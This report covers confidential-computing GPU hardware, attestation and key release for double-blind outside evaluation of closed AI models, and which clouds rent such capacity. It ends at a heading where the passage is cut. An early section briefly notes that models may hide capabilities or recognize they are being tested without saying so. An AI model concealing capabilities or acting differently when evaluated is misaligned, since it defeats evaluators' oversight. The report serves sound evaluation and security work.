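# Availability and pricing of confidential-computing GPU capacity for outside researchers

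## What confidential GPU capacity is and why outside researchers might need it

Confidential computing means running a program on hardware that keeps the program's memory encrypted and isolated from whoever operates the machine. It began on ordinary processors, and the chipmaker NVIDIA extended it to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Such machines are of interest for AI oversight because of a conflict between two parties who each have information they want to keep secret.

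RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through controlled interfaces, such as a chat product or an API (a channel through which programs send prompts and receive answers). The developer withholds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy could run it. Outside researchers, who study the model without working for the developer, may need to do more than send prompts, and may also need to keep their test questions secret. An API protects the weights, but the developer can read the questions sent through it, and a test loses its value if its questions leak into later training data. Researchers could keep their questions private by running a downloaded copy of the weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator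 who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. NVIDIA presents confidential computing as a way to protect both the developer and the researcher.

### Which studies need the weights

Researchers can do a good deal of useful work with only an API. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. It is enough for running benchmarks, finding some jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and making a first estimate of dangerous capabilities, especially if the developer switches off the safety filters or supplies a version without refusal training. Grey-box access adds the probabilities of each possible next word, a limited view of the model's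 internal state, and fine-tuning (further training) on the researcher's own data. White-box access adds all the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), and allows fine-tuning toward any objective.

Some questions call for white-box access. A researcher may look for an internal pattern that corresponds to lying, or alter a model's activations mid-run and watch how its behavior changes. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists three things that black-box tests cannot reliably detect: suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms, and hazardous knowledge that a developer failed to remove. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator, adds that a model may recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it in its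 reasoning, in which case only its internals could reveal this.

Researchers can study a model's internals without holding its weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on its own servers, or can invite researchers on site. Either arrangement would be enough for many studies, but the researcher has to trust the developer to run the right model, report results honestly and keep no copy of the tests. The case for confidential hardware is strongest when the researcher cannot accept those terms, or when the study has to run on a machine the developer does not control.

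### How the hardware keeps a secret

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but not data during computation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that running a model requires full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. While the model runs, an administrator of a normal server could read them from memory. Some mathematical methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts their overhead at up to 10,000 times. That rules them out for language models, so hardware protection is the practical substitute.

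Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is an isolated, encrypted area of a processor. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in dedicated circuitry that no software can read, including the operator's, and disappears when the enclave stops.

A confidential VM applies this to a whole virtual machine, the software-defined computer that a cloud customer normally rents. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Because the enclave contains a complete operating system, standard AI software runs in it with little trouble. But Chrapek and colleagues observe that users must then trust that whole operating system and its services, which is much more than they must trust with an older, narrower kind of enclave.

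The GPU is a separate device, and by default it has no access to a confidential VM's memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU's confidential mode lets the two exchange data securely. The GPU's driver, inside the VM, and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared key. The driver encrypts data and places it in a staging area of ordinary memory, the "bounce buffer". The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Anyone tapping the connection between the CPU and GPU records only ciphertext. The GPU also disables its debugging port and the performance counters that might reveal what it is computing. Encryption slows the work somewhat, and a job spread over several GPUs needs a multi-GPU mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study by security researchers, reports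 that existing programs run unchanged. It also criticizes NVIDIA for publishing too little about the system's workings for outsiders to examine it properly.

These protections help a remote party only if it can tell that they are switched on. Attestation makes this possible by having the hardware sign a report showing which machine, firmware and software are running. The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the key. During startup, each layer of software computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit changes) of the next layer before passing control to it. The signed report contains these hashes, and the remote party compares them with the values it expects. Trask and colleagues stress that a matching hash proves only that some fixed program is running. To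 know which program, someone must be able to compile the published source code and get the same hash.

The last component is key release. The developer delivers the weights encrypted and leaves the decryption key with a service that gives it only to a machine that has passed attestation.

These guarantees have limits. Trask and colleagues assume that the operator and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the secrecy. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes side channels (inference from timing, power use and the like), physical attacks, flaws in the software inside the VM, and a corrupt administrator of the key service. Excluding physical attacks matters more for a frontier model's weights than for most business data, because a thief with a large budget might well want the weights.

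### One job, from encrypted weights to results

Suppose an evaluator wants to run a private test on a closed model, using a server that belongs to neither the evaluator nor the model's owner. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how the model's weights get onto the server, and Trask and colleagues describe a procedure for the evaluator's part of the process.

1. The developer encrypts the weights, builds and signs the software image for the confidential VM, and writes a policy stating which hardware and software may receive the key. The operator stores the encrypted files and cannot read them.
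2. The operator puts the GPU into confidential mode and launches the VM. From then on the operator can see that a job is running and can cut its power or its network, but cannot look inside.
3. A verifier sends the VM a fresh random number, and the VM returns signed evidence about its processor, GPU and software that includes this number, so that nobody can replay an old report. Unexpected firmware or software, a disabled security feature, a revoked certificate or a GPU in the wrong state all lead to refusal.
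4. If the evidence passes, the key service sends the key into the VM over a secure channel. The weights become readable inside the protected memory of the processor and GPU, and nowhere else on that machine.
5. The evaluator checks the attestation independently and sends in the test over an encrypted connection. Neither the developer nor the operator can read the prompts.
6. The model runs, and the results go to the evaluator alone or to both parties, as they agreed beforehand. When the VM shuts down, the hardware destroys its memory keys.

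At step 4, the weights are readable to the software inside the VM, some of which may be the evaluator's. Encryption protects the weights from the operator, but it doesn't prevent a program inside the VM from copying them out. Preventing that requires control over what code runs and what data leaves. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, each side uploads its code, and nothing runs until both approve. Either side may redact passages that contain trade secrets, provided those passages call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

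Limiting what leaves the machine looks manageable for a benchmark, which outputs a table of scores. It is harder for interpretability work, because the researcher wants the model's internals as output. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that next-word probabilities alone can reveal a model's hidden dimensions, and *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists even the size of a model's weights among the facts a developer may want to hide. The ICML paper proposes a standard interface that would pass on analytical signals without raw parameters, and a controlled exit that would limit how much anyone could extract. According to that paper, the confidential hardware is ready for production, but this evaluation layer is a design that still has to be built and tested.

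Trials so far have been limited. In 2024, the developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran one using only public material: the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The first test with private material on both sides came in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The evaluation nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran private prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models, inside a confidential VM with a single H100. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the coordinating software, reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

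The pilot gave nobody access to the model's internals, and it protected the two sides unequally. Google owned the model, operated the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's proprietary code also went uninspected, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. The weights were at little risk on Google's own machines. The evaluators' prompts were more at risk, and keeping them secret required more trust in Google than the full scheme would.

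The pilot protected a closed model but did not examine its internals. In a second demonstration, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran interpretability tools on GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, across eight confidential H200 GPUs, using a platform from the company Tinfoil. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe the result on Tinfoil's site. GLM-5.1's weights were already public and needed no protection, so neither project has examined the internals of a closed model while protecting it.

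### Three places to run a study

Using the developer's own cluster worries the developer least, because the weights never leave it. Confidential mode there mainly protects the researcher's tests and gives the researcher evidence of what ran. Some developers go further and embed evaluators among their staff, which relies more on contracts and supervision than on encryption.

On a commercial cloud, a third company operates the machine and either side can rent it. Trask and colleagues have one party launch the enclave and pay for it, and that party's only added privilege is the ability to switch it off. The arrangement is neutral only when the cloud company is not also the developer. In the Google pilot, the same company was both.

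The remaining option is a public or shared computer, such as a government or university machine or one at a facility built for evaluations. It would suit a researcher with no cloud budget and a developer wary of commercial rivals. The ICML paper recommends a pilot facility and describes three layouts that distribute trust differently among the parties.

### Capable, configured and rentable

Cloud companies sell GPU time under terms that determine what a researcher can get. The definitions below follow Google Cloud's *Compute Engine instances provisioning models* and *Consider geographic distribution*, except the quota entry, which draws on Microsoft. Other providers use similar terms.

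| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GPU-hour | One GPU for one hour; eight GPUs for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours |
| Node | One server, usually with eight data-center GPUs |
| Region | A geographic area where a provider has data centers |
| Zone | An isolated part of a region; a given machine type may exist in only some zones |
| Quota | The most a customer may rent; Microsoft calls its quotas "credit limits, not capacity guarantees" |
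| On-demand | Capacity the customer starts at will, if any is free, and keeps as long as needed |
| Spot | Discounted capacity that the provider can take back at any time |
| Flex-start | Google's queue for capacity: the customer waits for a machine, then keeps it for up to seven days |
| Reserved | Capacity booked ahead for a set term |

An outside researcher can use a GPU to protect a model only if three conditions are met. First, the chip must support confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support across the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, which make up a large share of recent data-center hardware.

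The server must also be configured for confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* calls for a processor with SEV-SNP or TDX enabled in firmware, a host system prepared to launch confidential VMs, and a GPU already in confidential mode before the VM starts. Cloud customers cannot make some of these changes themselves because they don't control the host. NVIDIA also warns that a setup validated on one GPU generation or interconnect does not automatically carry over to another. For NVIDIA's container (packaged application) design, *Supported Platforms* requires the operator to put every GPU on the host in confidential mode, so a provider using that design cannot dedicate just one of a host's eight GPUs to confidential work for an occasional evaluator.

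Finally, a provider has to rent the server to outsiders, in a zone with free machines, and the customer needs enough quota. NVIDIA supports a confidential mode for nodes of eight H100s, but Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists the confidential H100 only as a machine with one GPU, in three zones, with no reservations and no way to join several machines into a cluster. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* further limits rentals to spot, which can be interrupted, and flex-start, which has a seven-day limit. An evaluator could repeat the Gemini pilot on that machine under either option, but could not rent eight confidential H100s from Google Cloud as a single node for a larger model.

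## Which GPU configurations can run in confidential mode

The number of GPUs that one confidential VM can use limits the size of the model a researcher can run, because the weights have to fit in the GPUs' combined memory. NVIDIA has raised the maximum from one GPU in 2023 to eight today, and it describes a rack that would protect 72 together. Each configuration also has requirements for the processor, the firmware and the other customers on the server, which limit what a provider can rent out.

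### One Hopper GPU, or eight

The oldest configuration gives a confidential VM one H100. According to the announcements collected in NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, early access began in July 2023 and general access in April 2024. The host assigns the physical GPU directly to the VM (passthrough), and data moves between the VM and the GPU through the encrypted bounce buffer. The H200, a later Hopper chip, works the same way but has 141 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB.

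In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) kept the limit of one GPU per VM in confidential mode and called it temporary. The same release added support for several such VMs on one server, each with its own GPU. Users must rent at least one whole GPU, even for a small model, because NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* rules out both of the company's methods for dividing a GPU among users in confidential mode.

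On Hopper, a confidential VM can use either one GPU or eight. The eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, is named after the link between processor and GPU. It gives a single VM all eight H100s or H200s in a node, along with the four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic between them. NVIDIA extended attestation to cover the switches as well as the GPUs, and made the mode generally available with its r570 driver. Eight H100s give the VM 640 GB of GPU memory, and eight H200s give it 1,128 GB. Pour Demain's demonstration on eight H200s presumably used this mode, since it is the only way to put several Hopper GPUs in one confidential VM.

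Protected PCIe encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPUs, but not data passing between the GPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA gave up NVLink encryption in this mode for speed. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* explains that other customers should not be able to intercept the unencrypted data, because the VM has sole use of the switches. Someone who can open the server and tap its circuits could still read this data, an attack that NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

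While a model answers prompts, its weights normally stay in place and the GPUs mostly exchange activations, so someone tapping the connections between GPUs would probably learn more about the evaluator's test than about the weights. Fine-tuning could reveal more about the weights, because it also sends gradients or updated weights between GPUs.

The August 2025 notes add practical limits. Protected PCIe worked only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs. It could not replace its encryption keys during a session, so getting new keys required shutting down the VM and starting again. The system also gives each encrypted transfer a unique number, and if the numbers run out, transfers fail and the program crashes. Researchers running a study for weeks would have to plan for restarts, each with a new attestation and key release.

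### Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption circuits in NVLink itself, so it can encrypt traffic between GPUs at close to full speed. But in August 2025, NVIDIA's software still supported only one B200, the main Blackwell data-center chip, per confidential VM. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs. Someone replied, promising the feature in a later release, and a user eventually confirmed that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver.

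*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), published by June 2026, reports measurements of this configuration from running language models on a server with eight B200s and an Intel processor. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the system was secure. They report that encryption covers copies between the processor and GPU, the channel that carries commands to the GPU, and NVLink. Each B200 had 183 GB of usable memory whether or not confidential mode was on, apart from a fixed reserve of 700 MB. Confidential mode removed the switches' ability to send one GPU's data to several others at once, so software that relied on this feature had to use another method.

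According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, multi-GPU support on Blackwell covers "up to 8" GPUs. This suggests that a VM could have two or four GPUs, whereas Hopper allows only one or eight. However, NVIDIA's container design does not allow two or four, so the sizes available to a customer depend on the provider's software.

The RTX PRO 6000 is a Blackwell card with no NVLink and 96 GB of memory, so it can hold a slightly larger model than an H100 can. NVIDIA added confidential support for the server edition in August 2025, but supports only one card per confidential VM. The memory chips sit outside the GPU package, and the card encrypts the traffic to them.

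The B300, a newer Blackwell chip, has 288 GB of memory, according to server maker Supermicro's product page *Secure AI*. The newest chip on NVIDIA's original platform list for confidential containers was the B200. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 added the B300, alone or in groups. NVIDIA has also published a test of a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server with an Intel processor, the 595 driver and modified versions of two open-source programs for running models.

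The main product in the Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, is a full rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72. It connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA lists 20.7 TB of total GPU memory, or 288 GB per GPU. It describes the rack as one security domain covering the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat called it the first platform to offer confidential computing at rack scale.

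*NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July 2026 that these racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Google's first rack was serving Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup with early access. It is unclear whether customers can rent a rack with confidential mode on. The article does not mention the mode, and NVIDIA's product pages do not name a provider that rents rack-scale protection or give a date when one will.

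The table compares the configurations. "AMD or Intel" means an AMD processor with SEV-SNP or an Intel processor with TDX. The memory totals for eight GPUs are eight times the single-GPU figure.

| GPUs in one confidential VM | GPU memory | NVLink traffic | Processor | When support arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 GB | Not used | AMD or Intel | April 2024; early access July 2023 |
| One H200 | 141 GB | Not used | AMD or Intel | By August 2025 |
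| Eight H100s, Protected PCIe | 640 GB | Unencrypted | AMD or Intel | By August 2025 |
| Eight H200s, Protected PCIe | 1,128 GB | Unencrypted | AMD or Intel | By August 2025 |
| One B200 | 183 GB usable | Not used | AMD or Intel | By August 2025 |
| Up to eight B200s | 1,464 GB usable | Encrypted | AMD or Intel | By June 2026 |
| One RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | None on this card | AMD or Intel | August 2025 |
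| One B300 | 288 GB | Not used | AMD or Intel | By mid-2026 |
| Up to eight B300s | 2,304 GB | Encrypted | AMD or Intel | By mid-2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (whole rack) | 20.7 TB | Encrypted | NVIDIA Vera | Announced January 2026; no confirmed rental |

A model that fits in memory may still need software that confidential mode restricts. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes list dozens of incompatible functions in CUDA, its programming platform, although the company advertises the mode as needing no code changes. Asad and Grunseid add that the mode disables detailed profiling and some timers. Most interpretability tools do not depend on these functions, and Pour Demain's demonstration is evidence that at least some of the tools run in confidential mode.

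Such tools move a lot of data, though. Every activation a researcher saves outside the GPU has to cross the encrypted link to the CPU, which Asad and Grunseid measured at roughly 10 GB per second for each GPU. Saving a terabyte of activations from one GPU would take about 100 seconds, which is tolerable occasionally but annoying if an experiment does it constantly.

### What the conditions do to supply

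NVIDIA has validated its container design on two generations of AMD server processors, Milan and Genoa, and two of Intel's, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. This processor requirement rules out servers with earlier Intel chips, whichever GPUs they have.

The firmware and drivers must also match. For Hopper, the August 2025 release required firmware version 1.8.0. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that a provider using confidential mode on that version cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. It also advises against version 1.6.0 for Protected PCIe, because a GPU might lose its internal connection to the server during startup. Some settings below the operating system must change too. A Lenovo Press guide tells the administrator to interrupt the server's startup and adjust several memory-encryption options to enable Intel's TDX.

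All this means taking a server out of service, updating it and testing it before any confidential customer can use it, and the setup then needs upkeep. The first version of the container design supported only Ubuntu 25.10 as the host operating system, an interim release that Ubuntu maintains for nine months. Version 1.1.0 added Ubuntu 26.04. NVIDIA warns that "Support status changes quickly" and asks operators to record the exact server model, firmware and settings they validated. It also attaches licensing requirements to production use. A provider with few confidential customers may reasonably decide that the upkeep isn't worth it.

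NVIDIA's container design requires confidential mode on every GPU in a host, so a provider cannot mix confidential and ordinary customers on the same host. The current platform guide also requires the provider to assign all of the host's GPUs to one VM, even if the job uses only one.

NVIDIA's documents conflict on that second requirement. The *Release Notes* for the first version of the container design apply it only to jobs that use several GPUs, and the August 2025 driver notes allow several VMs on one server with a GPU each. Most likely, the hardware can serve several one-GPU customers at once, but the container software is currently designed for one customer per host. A provider that builds its own system on confidential VMs may therefore have more freedom to share a server among customers than one that follows the container guide.

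If an evaluator wants one H100 for a week and the provider's servers have eight each, the evaluator's VM takes a whole server under the stricter rule, and somebody has to pay for the seven GPUs the study doesn't need. If the provider can run separate one-GPU VMs, it can rent out the other seven, but under the all-GPU rule only to customers who will also accept confidential mode. Any GPUs those customers don't rent sit idle, and the provider can't return the server to ordinary customers until the confidential ones leave.

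The rule suits large jobs better, since an evaluator who needs all eight GPUs leaves none idle. However, it is difficult to find an entire free node at once. Evaluators who need two or three Hopper GPUs are worst off, because they have to pay for eight.

### Why the work stays on one node

When a model or training run is too large for one node, ordinary clusters spread it over several using GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. This feature is unavailable in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report that turning the mode on blocks it, and NVIDIA's August 2025 notes also list it as incompatible.

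The reason goes back to the trust boundary. The network card sits outside it, so the GPU cannot let the card into its protected memory. Data has to take a detour instead:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and passes it to its own server's processor through the bounce buffer.
2. That processor sends it over the network to the processor in the other server.
3. The second processor passes it through another bounce buffer to the receiving GPU.

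The first and last steps use the same encrypted link as saved activations, which is slow because one processor core does the encryption for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that using more threads did not help. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU fell from about 10 GB per second to about 5. Four B200s sharing results over encrypted NVLink reached 156 GB per second. The two tests measure different kinds of transfer, but the gap is wide enough to show why engineers try to keep a job inside one node.

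Work across nodes is still possible despite the detour. The detour slows work most in training and in any method that splits each layer of a model among GPUs, because the GPUs then have to exchange results at every layer. If each node holds a block of consecutive layers, only the activations at the boundary between blocks need to move between nodes. Asad and Grunseid found that splitting a model by layers within one node adds almost no overhead in confidential mode. They did not measure transfers between nodes, so it is unknown whether the method would be fast enough there.

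In practice, providers do not offer confidential mode across several nodes. Google Cloud excludes its confidential H100 machines from clusters, and the cloud company Verda lists confidential multi-node training as future work. For now, the practical limit is one node, which on a B300 server has about 2.3 TB of GPU memory. Whether a frontier model fits depends on its size, its numerical precision, and how much memory the study needs.

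Engineers expect the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) to remove the detour. This standard lets a confidential VM accept a device, such as a GPU or a network card, into its trust boundary. The device can then read and write the VM's protected memory directly, while the hardware encrypts the traffic and checks it for tampering. If both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, they can exchange data directly again.

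TDISP requires matching support in the processor, GPU, network card and drivers, and as of June 2026 it was not yet shipping on the system that Asad and Grunseid used. It covers only the connections inside each server, so data on the network between servers would still need separate encryption.

A rack such as the Vera Rubin NVL72 avoids much of the problem by connecting 72 GPUs over NVLink, so a very large model can run without using the ordinary network. This makes it the most interesting configuration for studying frontier-size models, if anyone outside the large developers can get one in confidential mode.

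### Grace Blackwell racks and Confidential Bare Metal

Many cloud companies also have earlier racks, the GB200 or GB300 NVL72, which combine 72 Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors. It is hard to tell from NVIDIA's documentation whether these racks support confidential mode. Its platform list for confidential containers includes only AMD and Intel processors.

Some evidence suggests that Grace Blackwell products other than the GB10, the chip in a small desktop machine, can run in confidential mode. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether the GB10's lack of support applied to every Grace Blackwell product, and the reply was that it applied only to the GB10. Supermicro advertises the GB300 rack under the heading of confidential computing, but it covers the B300 server on the same page and does not distinguish what each can do.

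The most specific report is a Chinese news item, Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It says that NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and to eight-GPU Rubin servers on October 21, 2026, and that Google Cloud was extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks. Support on Grace Blackwell is therefore likely, at least since October, though NVIDIA's platform lists do not yet confirm it.

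Grace processors have neither SEV-SNP nor TDX, so a Grace rack cannot use the kind of confidential VM in the table above. It would need another form of protection, plausibly Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA announced on the same day.

"Bare metal" means that the customer rents the physical server and runs all the software on it, including the host operating system. With Confidential Bare Metal, unlike with a confidential VM, the customer controls the host. The product protects the customer against the company that owns the building and the machines, but the customer must still trust its own host software and administrators. NVIDIA says it is for AI labs and model providers that operate dedicated hosts.

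For outside research, this solves only part of the problem. If the developer rents the server, the evaluator has to trust the developer's administrators with the test. If the evaluator rents it, the developer has to trust the evaluator's administrators with the weights. Neither arrangement gives both sides the secrecy that a confidential VM aims for when a third party runs the host. Confidential Bare Metal could still make studies easier to arrange, because a developer could put a model on machines at a shared evaluation facility without trusting the facility's owner.

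It is also unlikely to be the cheap option. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* describes bare metal in general as having the best isolation between customers and the highest cost, and virtual machines as a better fit for most work.

The Sina item says the AI company Cohere plans to build Confidential Bare Metal into its Model Vault service. It also lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as supporting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but doesn't specify which form. NVIDIA's own pages confirm that the bare-metal product exists and who it is for, but they don't give a price, a region or a provider that an outside researcher could rent it from.

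## Which clouds rent confidential GPUs, where and on what terms

NVIDIA's hardware supports eight GPUs in one confidential VM, but few companies rent that configuration to the public. As of early December 2026, Microsoft and Google list confidential machines with a single GPU, and the published offers of eight GPUs come from smaller companies. Amazon's AWS uses its own security system instead of NVIDIA's confidential mode.

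### The large clouds

Microsoft Azure began selling confidential H100s in September 2024. Hande (2024), in *General Availability*, announced them for two regions, East US 2 and West Europe, and recommended them for small and medium-sized models. Microsoft still lists only one size, a VM with a single H100 that has 94 GB of memory instead of the usual 80.

Azure rents its confidential H100 machine on demand. CloudPrice's price-tracking page *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* listed it in four regions on November 7, 2026. Three were in the United States, and only subscribers can see the name of the fourth (West Europe is a fair guess, since the machine launched there). CloudPrice's page for the ordinary version, *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5*, listed 28 regions on December 2. CloudPrice estimates that a model with 33 billion parameters needs about 79 GB at 16-bit precision, which is close to the most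 the confidential machine can hold without compressing the weights.

Google Cloud rents two kinds of confidential GPU machine on very different terms. One has a single H100 and is available in three zones, in the Netherlands, Iowa and Ohio. The other has a single RTX PRO 6000 and is available in 36 zones across North America, Europe and Asia, but is still in preview, a trial stage before full release. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) states that the RTX machine is available in every region that has the ordinary version. Customers can rent the RTX machine on demand, as spot capacity, through flex-start or by reservation.

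One weakness of the RTX machine is that its processor uses AMD SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. According to Oracle's *Confidential Computing*, SEV-SNP adds stronger memory integrity protection and makes hardware-backed attestation possible. However, a Google customer quoted by Lugani and Narjala describes hardware-signed attestation of both the processor and the GPU on this machine. A developer would probably still ask Google exactly what that attestation proves before sending valuable weights there.

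Google rents its confidential H100 machine, which has one GPU, only as spot or through flex-start. According to Google Cloud's *Create an A3 High or A2 instance*, this restriction applies to every machine in the same H100 series with fewer than eight GPUs, whether or not it is confidential. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* still lists an on-demand surcharge for the H100 that nobody can currently pay, probably because Google calculates spot discounts from on-demand prices.

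A second obstacle to reservations does come from confidential computing. Google Cloud doesn't allow reservations for confidential VMs that use Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, even those without a GPU. The H100 machine uses TDX, so under the current rule customers couldn't reserve the confidential version even if Google began renting single H100s on demand. The rule doesn't apply to the RTX machine, presumably because it uses the older SEV.

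Google also supports the H100 in Confidential Space, a managed environment in which several parties can work on pooled data without showing it to each other or to Google. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced that Confidential Space customers can have an Intel service, rather than Google, verify the attestation. Google ran that check itself in the Gemini pilot, so a repeat that used Intel's service might remove one of the reasons the evaluators needed to trust Google.

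Google's list of machines that support confidential computing does not include A4X Max racks, so outside researchers have no published way to rent them in confidential mode.

AWS is the biggest gap in the market because the confidential-computing features it lists do not include NVIDIA's confidential mode. At the company's December 2026 conference, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said it had built the world's largest fleet of NVIDIA GPUs and planned to add two million more over two years (Haranas 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). On the same day, Buck (2026) announced in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* that AWS customers could rent Vera Rubin racks.

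AWS relies on Nitro, a system of chips and software designed to give its own staff no way into a customer's machine. In September 2025, AWS added attestation for Nitro machines, including those with GPUs (AWS, 2025). In a later presentation, AWS (2026) described a new Nitro component whose design it had formally verified, or mathematically proved, to isolate VMs.

With Nitro, AWS designs the security hardware, runs the data center and supplies the attestation, so a developer and an evaluator would both have to trust AWS. With NVIDIA's confidential mode, the companies that vouch for the chips are separate from the one that operates the machine. Even so, Nitro may well protect a model better than a poorly run server in confidential mode.

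Oracle does not list a confidential GPU machine either. An October 2026 copy of its table of supported machines contains only machines without GPUs. Oracle has published instructions for running B200s in confidential mode under its version of Linux, but those are for people who control their own servers.

The evidence about CoreWeave, a large cloud company that specializes in GPUs, is less clear. Sina's list of companies that support confidential computing includes CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, but gives no machine type, region or price for any of them. CoreWeave's own account of its security describes monitoring, compliance dashboards and a partnership with the security company CrowdStrike. CoreWeave may arrange confidential mode for large customers by contract, but that would be of little use to a research group that needs to know what it can rent and when.

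### Smaller clouds and eight-GPU machines

Verda, a European company, has the simplest offer for a large model. Its *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* lists confidential machines with eight B200s or eight B300s, on demand or as spot, at posted hourly prices. It also lists a machine with one RTX PRO 6000, but no B200 or B300 machine with fewer than eight GPUs. Verda advertises processing inside the European Union and lets customers check the attestation with their own tools.

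Phala's *TEE-ready GPUs for AI builders* offers more choice, but with longer minimum terms. Customers can order one or two H100s in the western US, or up to eight H200s there or in India, for at least 24 hours. They can also order up to eight B300s for at least 30 days. Phala also sells reserved "slots" for all three chips.

Phala's GPU counts are per order, and an order may span several VMs. Hopper supports one GPU or eight in a confidential VM, so an order of two H100s presumably comes as two VMs. A model that needs 120 GB of GPU memory would not fit in either, even though the order totals 160 GB.

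A third company, Corvex, put eight-GPU B200 systems into production on March 3, 2026, with encrypted traffic between the GPUs, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. That summary gives no regions, prices or minimum terms, so a researcher would have to ask Corvex.

More suppliers may follow. In June 2026, the Japanese cloud company Sakura Internet and its partner Acompany ran a model on H200s in confidential mode in one of Sakura's data centers in Japan, as a test rather than a product launch. クラウド Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026) reports that the test succeeded and used Sakura's existing bare-metal service.

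The table gives the position in early December 2026, except where it shows another date.

| Provider | Confidential GPU | Most in one VM | Where | Rental terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | H100, 94 GB | 1 | 4 regions, at least 3 in the US (November 7) | On demand, within quota |
| Google Cloud | H100 | 1 | 3 zones: Netherlands, Iowa, Ohio | Spot, or flex-start for up to 7 days; quota needed; no reservations |
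| Google Cloud | RTX PRO 6000 (preview) | 1 | 36 zones | On demand, spot, flex-start or reserved; quota needed |
| Verda | B200 or B300 | 8 | European Union | On demand or spot; eight GPUs only |
| Verda | RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | European Union | On demand or spot |
| Phala | H100 | 1, in orders of up to 2 | Western US | 24-hour minimum, or reserved |
| Phala | H200 | 8 | Western US, India | 24-hour minimum, or reserved |
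| Phala | B300 | 8 | Eastern and western US | 30-day minimum, or reserved |
| Corvex | B200 | 8 | Not published | Not published; in production since March |
| AWS | None with NVIDIA's mode | – | – | Uses Nitro instead |
| Oracle | None listed (October) | – | – | – |
| CoreWeave | Reported support, no listed machine | – | – | Not published |

### What the terms mean for a research group

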